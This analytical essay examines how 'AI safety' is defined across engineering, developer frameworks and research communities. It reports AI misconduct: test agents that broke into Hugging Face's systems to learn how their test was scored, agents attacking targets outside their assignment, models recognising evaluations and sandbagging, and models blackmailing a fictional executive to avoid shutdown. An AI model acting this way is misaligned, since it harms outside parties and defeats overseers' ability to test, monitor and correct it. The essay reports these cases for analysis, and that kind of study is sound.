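*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) makes the fullest case that the meaning widened. It borrows the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in 2016 that concepts of harm tend to expand over time. In one of his examples, researchers in the 1970s used "bullying" for intentional, repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. Later they also applied it to single or unintentional acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep because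 the concept extends down to milder cases. They also applied it to adults in offices and to people online, which he calls horizontal creep because the concept extends to new kinds of case.

Fearnley and Habli measure any change in the meaning of "safety" against the engineers' definition, which limits harm to human health, property and the environment. They chose this baseline because AI researchers have borrowed many methods from safety engineering, standards such as IEC 61508 depend on the definition, and safety scientists broadly agree on it.

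Fearnley and Habli find horizontal creep, the spread of a term to new kinds of harm, in two directions. The first is towards systemic injustice. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked the government in 2023 for an "expansive" definition, and its own list of harms included poor working conditions in the AI supply chain. The second is towards existential risk, which Fearnley and Habli consider a new kind of harm because it includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value, as well as deaths.

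Fearnley and Habli's evidence for vertical creep concerns mental health. Safety engineers have long worried about trauma and about crowded cockpit displays that overload pilots. Chatbot researchers now also worry about low mood, loneliness and emotional dependence, and some have proposed that safety tests for language models measure the effect on users' emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli add that a harm that is mild for most people may be serious for a vulnerable user, and that a chatbot can adapt its replies to that user's weaknesses.

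They attribute the growth mainly to the technology. A nuclear plant's control system followed fixed rules inside clear boundaries, so it could cause only certain kinds of harm. A chatbot can hold open-ended conversations with millions of people on any subject, so its designers have to consider harms that didn't apply to a reactor.

Fearnley and Habli think assessors who look for more kinds of harm are more likely to notice how risks interact and where reducing one increases another. They also think safety cases could become clearer, because a developer who claims that a system is "safe" would have to say which harms and which people the claim covers, and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

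The drawbacks Fearnley and Habli list include quarrels over what the field is for and a backlash from engineers who don't want to be associated with effective altruism. Blurred boundaries also make it harder to decide who is responsible for a problem such as unfair lending, and they help developers present a general improvement in a model's abilities as progress on safety, a practice critics call "safetywashing". Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the change is progress or regress overall. They warn that "safety" could become meaningless in practice if everything counts as a safety issue, but that clinging to the traditional definition could leave real harms unaddressed. They advise people to say which meaning they are using.

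Their examples show that broad uses exist, but not how common they are. They also acknowledge that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety, rather than following one group's usage over time. This difference matters most for existential risk, which Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing about long before modern chatbots. They did not develop the idea by extending an engineering standard. Two ideas with separate origins came to share a name, which looks more like a merger than gradual creep.

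Whether the meaning seems to have widened or narrowed also depends on the baseline. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, starts from the small group of people who used the phrase for catastrophic risks for most of the previous decade, so bias and privacy look like later additions. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told him that safety work on algorithms had been broad from the beginning and that Britain's institute had tried to narrow it. Fearnley and Habli cite the same institute as evidence of widening. The institute's list of harms was long compared with a reactor standard, but Nelson was comparing it with what technology companies' trust and safety teams already did.

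Concept creep also explains developers' priorities less well. Vertical creep extends the idea of harm to less severe cases, whereas Anthropic based its first safety levels on the potential for catastrophe. The theory can explain why discrimination became a safety topic, but not why a company would then build its main safety policy around mass casualties.

### Two communities, one word

That emphasis makes more sense as the working definition of a particular group. In *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how one such group sustains itself. They treated it as an "epistemic community", meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. They traced the ideas behind it, including effective altruism and existential risk, and analysed four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research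 papers, and prize competitions.

They use an imaginary computer science student to illustrate how these fit together. She joins a student club that reads *Superintelligence*, finds forums where people debate AI's effect on humanity's future, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings she reads papers from the same forums on how to make those models safer. In this way, moral convictions can become a research agenda and then reach a company's products. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried sped this up by funding many of the community's projects through his FTX Future Fund. The fund closed after his exchange went bankrupt, but the community carried on.

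According to Ahmed and colleagues, AI safety practitioners generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events" caused by the use of machine learning. Fearnley and Habli quote this as a description of the discipline, as do Harding and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers who propose their own definition. This reads too much into it, because Ahmed and colleagues studied people who share an interest in existential risk and deliberately left out parallel communities such as AI ethics researchers. An engineer who certifies train brakes would be unlikely to take part in the studied community's forums or competitions. The definition is good evidence of what one influential community means by "AI safety", but it doesn't show how many other people use the term that way.

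Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap!*, measured a related divide between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped co-authorship and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one side, far more than when they shuffled the labels at random. About 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the sides. The separation is incomplete, since 51% of researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both lists.

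This split, however, is between safety and ethics, not between catastrophe and engineering. None of the twelve conferences specialises in traditional safety engineering, and Roytburg and Miller count both robustness and existential risk as safety research. Engineers and people worried about extinction sometimes work together, as they did on the International AI Safety Report. But each meaning still has its own institutions, which suggests that both persist. A plant engineer who applies IEC 61508 still has to show how often a shutdown valve may fail, whatever an AI company means by a "safe" model.

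One person can also hold both meanings. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) distinguishes the *manifest* concept, the definition people believe they are using, from the *operative* concept, the one that guides their decisions. Many researchers would agree that AI safety means preventing harm from AI, yet treat work on bias or privacy as marginal when they choose projects or conferences. Wikipedia's entry combined the two meanings, defining the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adding that it was particularly concerned with existential risk. The field may therefore look narrower when judged by what people prioritise than by how they define it.

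### Should "AI safety" cover every harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the broad definition to guide decisions too. They propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and using AI systems. They compare this with a definition limited to catastrophes from future systems and another that treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They think a good definition should explain what the field's standard projects have in common and, if adopted, help reduce harm.

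Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the catastrophe definition fails to explain the field because most technical research uses existing models, and its methods work the same way whether the harm is large or small. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text, so studying one helps researchers understand the other. Under the catastrophe definition, such a study would count as AI safety only if the researchers also argued that the results would apply to more powerful systems. If two teams ran similar experiments, only the team already worried about future catastrophe would be likely to make that argument and have its work counted. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping, and add that developers could use the narrow definition to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

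They object to the engineering definition because it would restrict the field's methods. They accept that safety engineers also try to prevent harm, and that much work on robustness already resembles engineering. But if research had to use engineering methods to count as AI safety, the field would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, as well as proposals to license large training runs. Experts in those subjects would also lose influence over policy. This argument challenges the strong claim that AI safety *is* a kind of engineering, but not the more modest view that developers should apply engineering methods wherever they fit.

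Harding and Kirk-Giannini deny that their definition is trivially broad, since it excludes research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on how AI could help people to flourish. They also answer the worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophe. Work on catastrophic risks would lose its automatic priority but could still come first if it offered the best prospect of reducing harm, though they suspect that it would not.

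The argument about reducing harm is weaker than it looks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a community that ranks every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent, and compare it with communities that rule some projects out in advance. This setup almost guarantees that the first community prevents more harm. Real funders have no reliable way to compare a small chance of a pandemic with the certainty of some unfair loans, and groups that each specialise in one problem might prevent more harm than a single field that tries to rank them all. Their definition also describes a field of research rather than what makes a particular system safe. A team that halves the error rate of software for choosing military targets is doing AI safety by this standard, but the software may still be far too dangerous to use.

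Critics of such a broad meaning worry that the word will stop being useful. John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford, complained after the Bletchley summit that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun", as Fearnley and Habli report. Albergotti asks readers to imagine that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American agency that protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. No agency or profession could do all of that well. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and making sure banks lend fairly are different projects and need different names.

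Albergotti's comparison is a better argument against giving one team a broad job than against giving a word a broad meaning. "Health" covers both dentistry and epidemics, but different specialists handle them. As well as a broad meaning for "safety", Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear in the same venues, and they think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. It is fair to ask whether a combined team can be expert in both credit scoring and pathogens.

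Albergotti also feared that disputes over diversity would turn politicians against work on bioweapon risks if both were called "safety". But the word's broad meaning alone can't explain why the American and British institutes later dropped it from their names, since Nelson had described the American approach as broad and the British one as narrow.

People who want a narrower meaning for "AI safety" disagree about what to exclude. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) would restore the engineers' division between accidents and attacks. Safety would cover unintended harms, from biased decisions to human extinction, and malicious misuse would move to security. Yudkowsky, by contrast, would put biased lending under another name.

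## Is preventing catastrophe a departure from safety engineering?

The engineering and catastrophe-prevention meanings of "AI safety" can be compatible. Engineers have always tried to prevent disasters, so a developer that checks whether its models could help someone start a pandemic may be applying established safety practice to a new technology. Khlaaf and West disagree, arguing that safety engineers study what can go wrong in a specified use, whereas AI developers study what goals a system might have or what a criminal might do with it. The engineering tradition supports the concern with loss of control better than the concern with CBRN uplift, and events in 2026 have made that difference clearer.

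### Rare disasters in older industries

Aviation regulators set their strictest standard for catastrophic failures, which must be "extremely improbable". Under *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), an American rule for large aircraft, this means the failure is not expected to occur in the total operating life of all aeroplanes of a type. Sassofia (2023), an aviation training company, defines catastrophic failures as those that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

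According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European rules for the most strictly regulated class of vertical take-off aircraft allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours and a minor one once in a thousand. If 1,000 such aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would fly 90 million hours in total. At the permitted rate, the expected number of catastrophic failures in that time would be 0.09, so most engineers who work to this limit will never see the accident they are trying to prevent.

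Nuclear engineers think in a similar way. Khlaaf and West cite both the upper limit on risk that Chauncey Starr proposed for nuclear power and his much stricter design target of one death a year per 100 million people. He put this target at about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. Societal risk, a separate measure that covers events with many deaths, gives regulators a reason to worry about a large accident even where each resident's own risk is tiny. Leveson wrote in 2004 that tolerance for single accidents was falling because new technology could harm more people at once. A general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users continues that trend.

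Since risk combines severity with likelihood, a developer can defend giving priority to catastrophes by comparing expected deaths. If releasing a model carries a one-in-10,000 chance of contributing to an epidemic that kills a million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths, which is worse than a defect that is certain to kill 50. But the probability in this example is invented. An aircraft engineer can estimate the chance of a failure from tests of parts and records of earlier flights, while there are no comparable records of epidemics that AI models contributed to.

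The arithmetic fails if the harm is extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the risk infinite. It suggests using the British principle of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which the person responsible keeps reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because no effort is disproportionate to an infinite gain. Somebody still has to put a finite value on the catastrophe or decide that some probabilities are too small to count. The American military standard MIL-STD-882E avoids the difficulty by capping its severity scale at "Catastrophic", a category that includes both one death and a million deaths.

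These industries therefore offer a good precedent for giving great weight to rare disasters, but not for a safety policy that covers only mass-casualty events. The European rules that allow one catastrophic failure in a billion hours also limit minor failures, and Starr observed that democratic governments weigh individual risk as well as societal risk.

### Safety as control

Systems theory provides another defence of the developers. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that standard tools, including fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment, rely on an outdated assumption that accidents begin with a failed component. Software doesn't wear out, and it usually contributes to a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended.

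Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Designers state constraints on the system's behaviour, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor, and then make sure people or machines can enforce them. In this theory, risk depends on how well the controls enforce the constraints. She contrasts this with defining risk by the probability and severity of failures.

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies the theory to AI. He sets out four things that a controller needs, whether it is a person or a program:

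- a goal that includes the safety constraints
- a way to act on the process
- a way to observe its state
- an accurate model of how it behaves

Dobbe's example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Some families lost their homes. In his analysis, the system relied on illegitimate information about people, took no account of what a false accusation would do to them, and had no safeguard against making one. A more accurate program would have spared some families but left the rest unprotected from its mistakes.

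Loss of control fits this theory closely. If an AI agent is acting outside its operators' direction, the operators have lost at least one of the things on Dobbe's list. They may be unable to see what the agent is doing, unable to stop it, or wrong in believing it is confined to a test. An engineer can study each of these problems without deciding whether the agent has desires or is more intelligent than a person.

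But Dobbe disagrees with the developers about where to look for the danger. He repeats the objection he and Raji made to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that it concentrates on the model and neglects its use. He thinks engineers should expect models to fail and scrutinize mainly the safeguards around them. In his 2025 response to the International AI Safety Report, he also insists that no model is safe in isolation. Control theory supports the developers' worry about loss of control, but it gives them little reason to look for the danger mainly inside the model.

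The argument from control also partly conflicts with the argument from rare disasters. Aviation regulators ask for a probability, and Leveson doubts that probabilities describe how software causes accidents. A developer could use severity to decide which losses matter most and control theory to decide how to prevent them, but it couldn't then claim the numerical assurance that an aircraft manufacturer provides.

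Feakins and colleagues show what a combination might look like by outlining a safety case whose main claim is that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Under that claim they place two hazardous events, CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment (in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others). For each, the developer would have to produce evidence of controls during development, at release and afterwards. For CBRN, that might mean examining the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, adding safeguards where refusals are imperfect, and having a named person accept the remaining risk.

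Two of these three researchers are safety engineers, and they object strongly to how AI developers build safety cases, but they accept that a safety case can properly address catastrophic AI risks. They also ask why goal misspecification (giving a system the wrong objective) should count as a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. A company that sets such a minimum is making a policy choice rather than an engineering calculation.

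### Intent, misuse and speculation

Khlaaf and West think developers have departed from safety engineering. In their account, a safety engineer starts with what a system is for and asks what hazards arise when people use it for that purpose. Developers who test for alignment and dangerous capabilities instead ask whether the system might have harmful aims of its own and whether somebody might misuse it. Khlaaf and West add that misuse is an old problem, familiar from nuclear proliferation and cybercrime. They also call the feared capabilities speculative, because they think researchers attribute autonomy to models on the basis of hypothetical scenarios.

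Established practice supports them on misuse. In Sassofia's list of aviation terms, an "event" can be a gust of wind, a bird strike or a fire in the cabin, but the term "does not cover sabotage". Airlines do guard against bombs, but security staff do that work. Feakins and colleagues note that the paperwork has also historically been split into safety cases and security cases, especially in defence.

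Khlaaf and West are less consistent about intent. They write that safety concerns failures in an attempt to fulfil a system's purpose, "and not the intent itself", but their own definition of safety includes preventing undesirable effects "due to the system intent itself". Under that wider definition, a system with a harmful objective is unsafe even if it pursues the objective without error.

Other researchers who draw on engineering also count harm from systems that work well. Dobbe's example is accurate facial recognition, which malicious people can use to persecute a minority more reliably. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes hazards that come from competence, where a model succeeds at something people don't want, from those that come from failure. For CBRN risk, which belongs in the first group, Chin calls the model's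 capability the hazard, the release of a weapon the event, and mass injury and death the consequence, though he admits that choosing what to label the hazard is partly subjective.

Dobbe, following Leveson, defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss under the worst conditions outside the system. This definition is meant to focus designers on what they can control. An AI developer can't control whether a terrorist group has a laboratory, but it can influence who uses its model and which questions the model answers. "The model gives weapons help to a dangerous user" is therefore a more useful hazard than "the model contains a lot of knowledge about biology". Knowledge becomes dangerous only in combination with access, weak safeguards and somebody's intention to kill. Khlaaf and West are right that a test of knowledge alone leaves out most of this combination.

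### Agents that left their tests

When Khlaaf and West published their paper in April 2025, the main evidence for loss of control came from thought experiments and artificial tests. That changed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had publicly identified the source. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI (2026) said it had found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

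METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR judged that the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test was scored. This resembles the reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues described in 2016, except that the agents looked for a loophole in somebody else's computer systems.

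Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic said three of its models had also breached three outside organisations, during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Reuters reported Anthropic's disclosure of a fourth incident in September. The public evidence for these breaches relies more on Anthropic's own account than the evidence in the Hugging Face case, where the victim and outside investigators also published findings. But a company has little reason to invent breaches by its own models.

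Whether these were malfunctions in the engineer's sense depends on what OpenAI specified. If it required the agents to stay inside the test, then the agents violated their specification, and so did the barriers that should have kept them there. If that requirement was missing or incomplete, the fault lay in the specification. The agents' skill at breaking into computers was not a fault, since the test was meant to measure it. As with the Mars Polar Lander, capable components combined to produce a result that nobody wanted.

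Under Leveson's definition, the July break-in was an accident because the loss was unplanned and unacceptable. It fits the American military's definition of a mishap less neatly, because it is not known to have caused injury, physical damage or environmental harm. Hugging Face was attacked, but no one at OpenAI had ordered the attack, so the incident counts as a safety matter under the usual division between accidents and malicious acts.

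Dobbe's four conditions help show what went wrong. OpenAI could act, and it moved to contain the agents once it knew what had happened. But that was nine days after the attack began, so its observation was poor. Its understanding of the process was also wrong, because supposedly isolated agents were in contact with one another. Someone investigating a chemical spill would ask much the same questions about the plant's sensors and what its operators believed.

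Engineers and AI developers now both use "safety" to cover loss of control. OpenAI has since used something close to a reliability requirement. According to Reuters, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has measured a related failure as a rate, a method engineers would recognise. *The Next Web* reported in September that an early version of the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model. The institute had switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.

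The incidents partly rebut the charge of speculation. Agents have crossed boundaries that their developers thought were secure, and they did so during security testing, an identifiable use for which an engineer could have written down the hazard in advance. The incidents don't show that agents could cause a catastrophe. People regained control, and developers had set many of these agents to practise hacking, so their behaviour is little evidence of what an office assistant would do. The incidents also support one of Khlaaf and West's own principles, because the danger came from the model, its surroundings and the monitoring together, and a score for hacking ability alone could not have revealed it.

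### How much do models help with biological weapons?

The best experimental evidence for CBRN uplift is weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed a core sequence of practical laboratory tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

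Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion, though the result looks encouraging on its own. A trial of this size would miss even a doubling of the success rate more than half the time. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI somewhat reducing novices' chances of success or more than doubling them. The trial is still evidence against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots turned most beginners into capable laboratory workers.

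Newer models may be more useful, and developers express more concern in their assessments. OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex treats the model as "High" in biology, a level the company associates with meaningful help to novices in making known threats. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

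These conclusions don't contradict the trial, because Hong and colleagues studied beginners using older models, while Anthropic's warning concerns people who already have money and expertise. The evidence also differs in quality. A randomised trial can separate the model's effect from the user's skill, whereas a system card records a developer's judgement of its own product. The developer may be cautious in setting a risk level or generous in deciding that a higher one doesn't apply. By early October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial using a 2026 model.

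"Speculative" is therefore too strong a word for CBRN uplift, though its size remains very uncertain. Better measurements would not resolve Khlaaf and West's other objection, because a person who uses a model to make a weapon is still committing a deliberate attack. Some engineers have extended control theory to security by including deliberate acts among the causes of a loss. Calling the result "safety" is a choice to merge two fields that aviation and defence have usually kept separate. An armed force that buys a model with excellent safeguards against weapons misuse still knows very little about whether the model can distinguish a tank from a bus.

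### Misalignment as a military risk

The overlap on loss of control bears more directly on military use. In *Off Target* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu argue that armed forces should worry about misalignment as something "beyond mere unreliability". By misalignment they mean that a system has learned to pursue an objective other than the intended one. CNAS, a Washington think tank, received funding for the report from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

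Suppose software learns to find missile launchers from photographs in which a certain kind of lorry always stands nearby. It may learn to find the lorries instead, and it will still do very well in tests that use similar photographs. Making software more capable ordinarily reduces its errors, but here it would make the software better at finding the wrong target. Withers and colleagues give this as their first reason for treating misalignment separately. Their second is that the wrong objective may stay hidden until conditions change. Their third is that a misaligned system may take a series of consistent steps in the wrong direction, or even resist correction, while a merely unreliable system makes scattered mistakes.

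Much of this would be familiar to Leveson, since design errors have always been able to survive testing. Engineers deal with the lorry problem by testing on launchers without lorries. A less familiar danger is a system that behaves differently because it is being tested. CNAS cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising some misalignment tests more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often.

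This threatens a basic assumption of test and evaluation, that a system will act in the field as it did in tests. The assumption has failed before. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions while the test ran. But people at the company had put that software there, and investigators could find it. A model may learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and nobody can yet reliably detect it by inspecting the model's billions of numerical parameters.

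CNAS offers reasons to expect more misalignment in war. Combat produces situations that the training data didn't cover, and an enemy will try to create them. Developers also train models to be honest and harmless, while military work can require secrecy, deception and force, but only when properly authorised. These reasons are plausible, but CNAS acknowledges that researchers have done little work on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave. It also concedes that some of the most striking experiments, such as one in which models blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down, were contrived, and that misbehaviour in real use had so far been milder. CNAS published this in March 2026, a few months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

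One of its recommendations is an exercise in which a team of people would assume the model is misaligned. They would receive the access such a model would have, such as the ability to send emails or change code, and look for ways to cause harm without the operators noticing. This follows Dobbe's advice to expect the model to fail and examine the safeguards around it. The exercise would not measure how often the same model misreads a photograph when nothing is wrong with its objective. An armed force still needs ordinary reliability testing in the conditions of use to measure that, which CNAS regards as a related but separate task.

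## What do developers' safety frameworks cover, and what do they leave out?

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy naming dangerous capabilities and the safeguards that each one triggers. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), twelve companies had one by the end of 2025. These policies are the closest the industry has come to writing down what it means by safety, and they now have some legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to have a framework.

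Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all set thresholds for help with weapons, and most also cover hacking and loss of control. None sets a threshold for how often a model makes ordinary mistakes. The companies measure such mistakes and restrict some risky uses, but they do this in other documents, where a bad result doesn't automatically trigger any action.

### What triggers a safeguard?

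Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. It has four thresholds, which Anthropic would reach in these circumstances:

- A model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage.
- A model could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind, one that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.
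- People rely heavily on a model that has access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for hacking. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. In April 2026, it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026).

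OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each risk the company tracks. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In biology, a model is High if it can give novices meaningful help. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention.

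Even the possibility that a model has reached a threshold can delay a developer's work and raise its computing costs. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also kept many Astra training and evaluation jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure environments. The monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

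OpenAI announced in the same post that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. The old thresholds stayed in use in the meantime. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. OpenAI's November overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, groups its safeguards by stage, from isolated test environments during research to protection against misuse after release.

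The other three companies' frameworks follow a similar pattern. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels", and most of them depend on whether a model would add to expected harm "at severe scale", which the company does not quantify. Meta started from a list of catastrophic scenarios and planned to stop development if a model would uniquely enable one of them. xAI preferred to base its thresholds on test scores.

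| Developer and version | Risk domains | What triggers a safeguard | Reliability, malfunction or military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned models; automated research | Significant help with weapons; plausible ability to commit sabotage; replacement of research staff or a doubled pace of progress | Weapons development is a field where automation could upset the balance of power; government is a possible future setting for sabotage |
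| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | High or Critical capability | Military systems are possible targets for hackers; models may perform differently in tests |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; reasoning that could undermine human control | A critical capability level | No level for ordinary errors |
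| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Significant help towards a listed scenario, or uniquely enabling it | No threshold for ordinary errors |
| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | Answering 1 in 20 or more restricted queries; lying in half or more of the cases in an honesty test | A limit on lying, but none on honest mistakes |

xAI's second limit comes closest to a reliability requirement, since it is a maximum failure rate. But the test measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. A model that sincerely misreads a report would pass.

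OpenAI does write about reliability, but mostly as a sign of danger. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, sorts models into three tiers for loss of control. A model that reliably completes well-defined coding tasks belongs in Tier 1, and one that can reliably evade detection belongs in Tier 2. This makes sense for this risk, because a less competent model is less able to cause harm on purpose. But it also means that a model that often fails at its work would rank as less dangerous, whatever depends on that work.

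### How does OpenAI choose which risks to track?

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria in the Preparedness Framework:

- The risk is plausible, so that somebody can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- It is measurable, because OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm.
- It is severe, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or that the economy would lose hundreds of billions of dollars.
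- It is "net new", in that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm is immediate once the outcome occurs, or nobody has a feasible way of preventing it from then on.

OpenAI says it based these criteria partly on Meta's framework. A risk that fails one of them may still go on a second list, called "research categories", which the company studies without setting full thresholds. That list includes nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in an evaluation than it would under real conditions. Military testers have a similar worry, but OpenAI responds to sandbagging by correcting its estimate of what the model can do, and it has no category for a model that performs badly both in evaluations and under real conditions.

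OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion, with a Critical level at which a model could talk almost anyone into acting on a belief against their own interest. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called this "entirely unpersuasive". He accepted that society has to respond to many kinds of persuasion, but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

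Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. OpenAI then had to consider the subject again for legal reasons, because the European code of practice names manipulation as one of four risks that developers must assess. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its governance framework, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, so the company now has its own list of risks and a longer one that regulators require. It still calls its work on manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

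Ordinary mistakes in military work would probably fail two of OpenAI's five criteria. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after intelligence officers mistook the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Three deaths are far below the threshold of thousands, and the outcome is not net new because the officers made the mistake without AI. One could argue that AI lets staff assess far more buildings than before, making errors possible on a new scale. OpenAI's wording leaves room for that argument, but anyone making it would still have to show how such errors could cause thousands of casualties or an enormous economic loss.

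Looking for net new harm is a reasonable way to find dangers that no existing authority is watching for, but it works badly for familiar dangers that a new product makes more common.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

The words "catastrophic" and "severe" refer to very different amounts of harm in the American military's system safety standard, California's SB 53 and the developers' own policies. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025.

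| Source | Term | People harmed | Financial loss | Counted over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-882E | Catastrophic | One death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | One mishap |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | More than $1 billion in property | A single incident |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
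| Anthropic | Catastrophic risk | No number | No number | Not stated |

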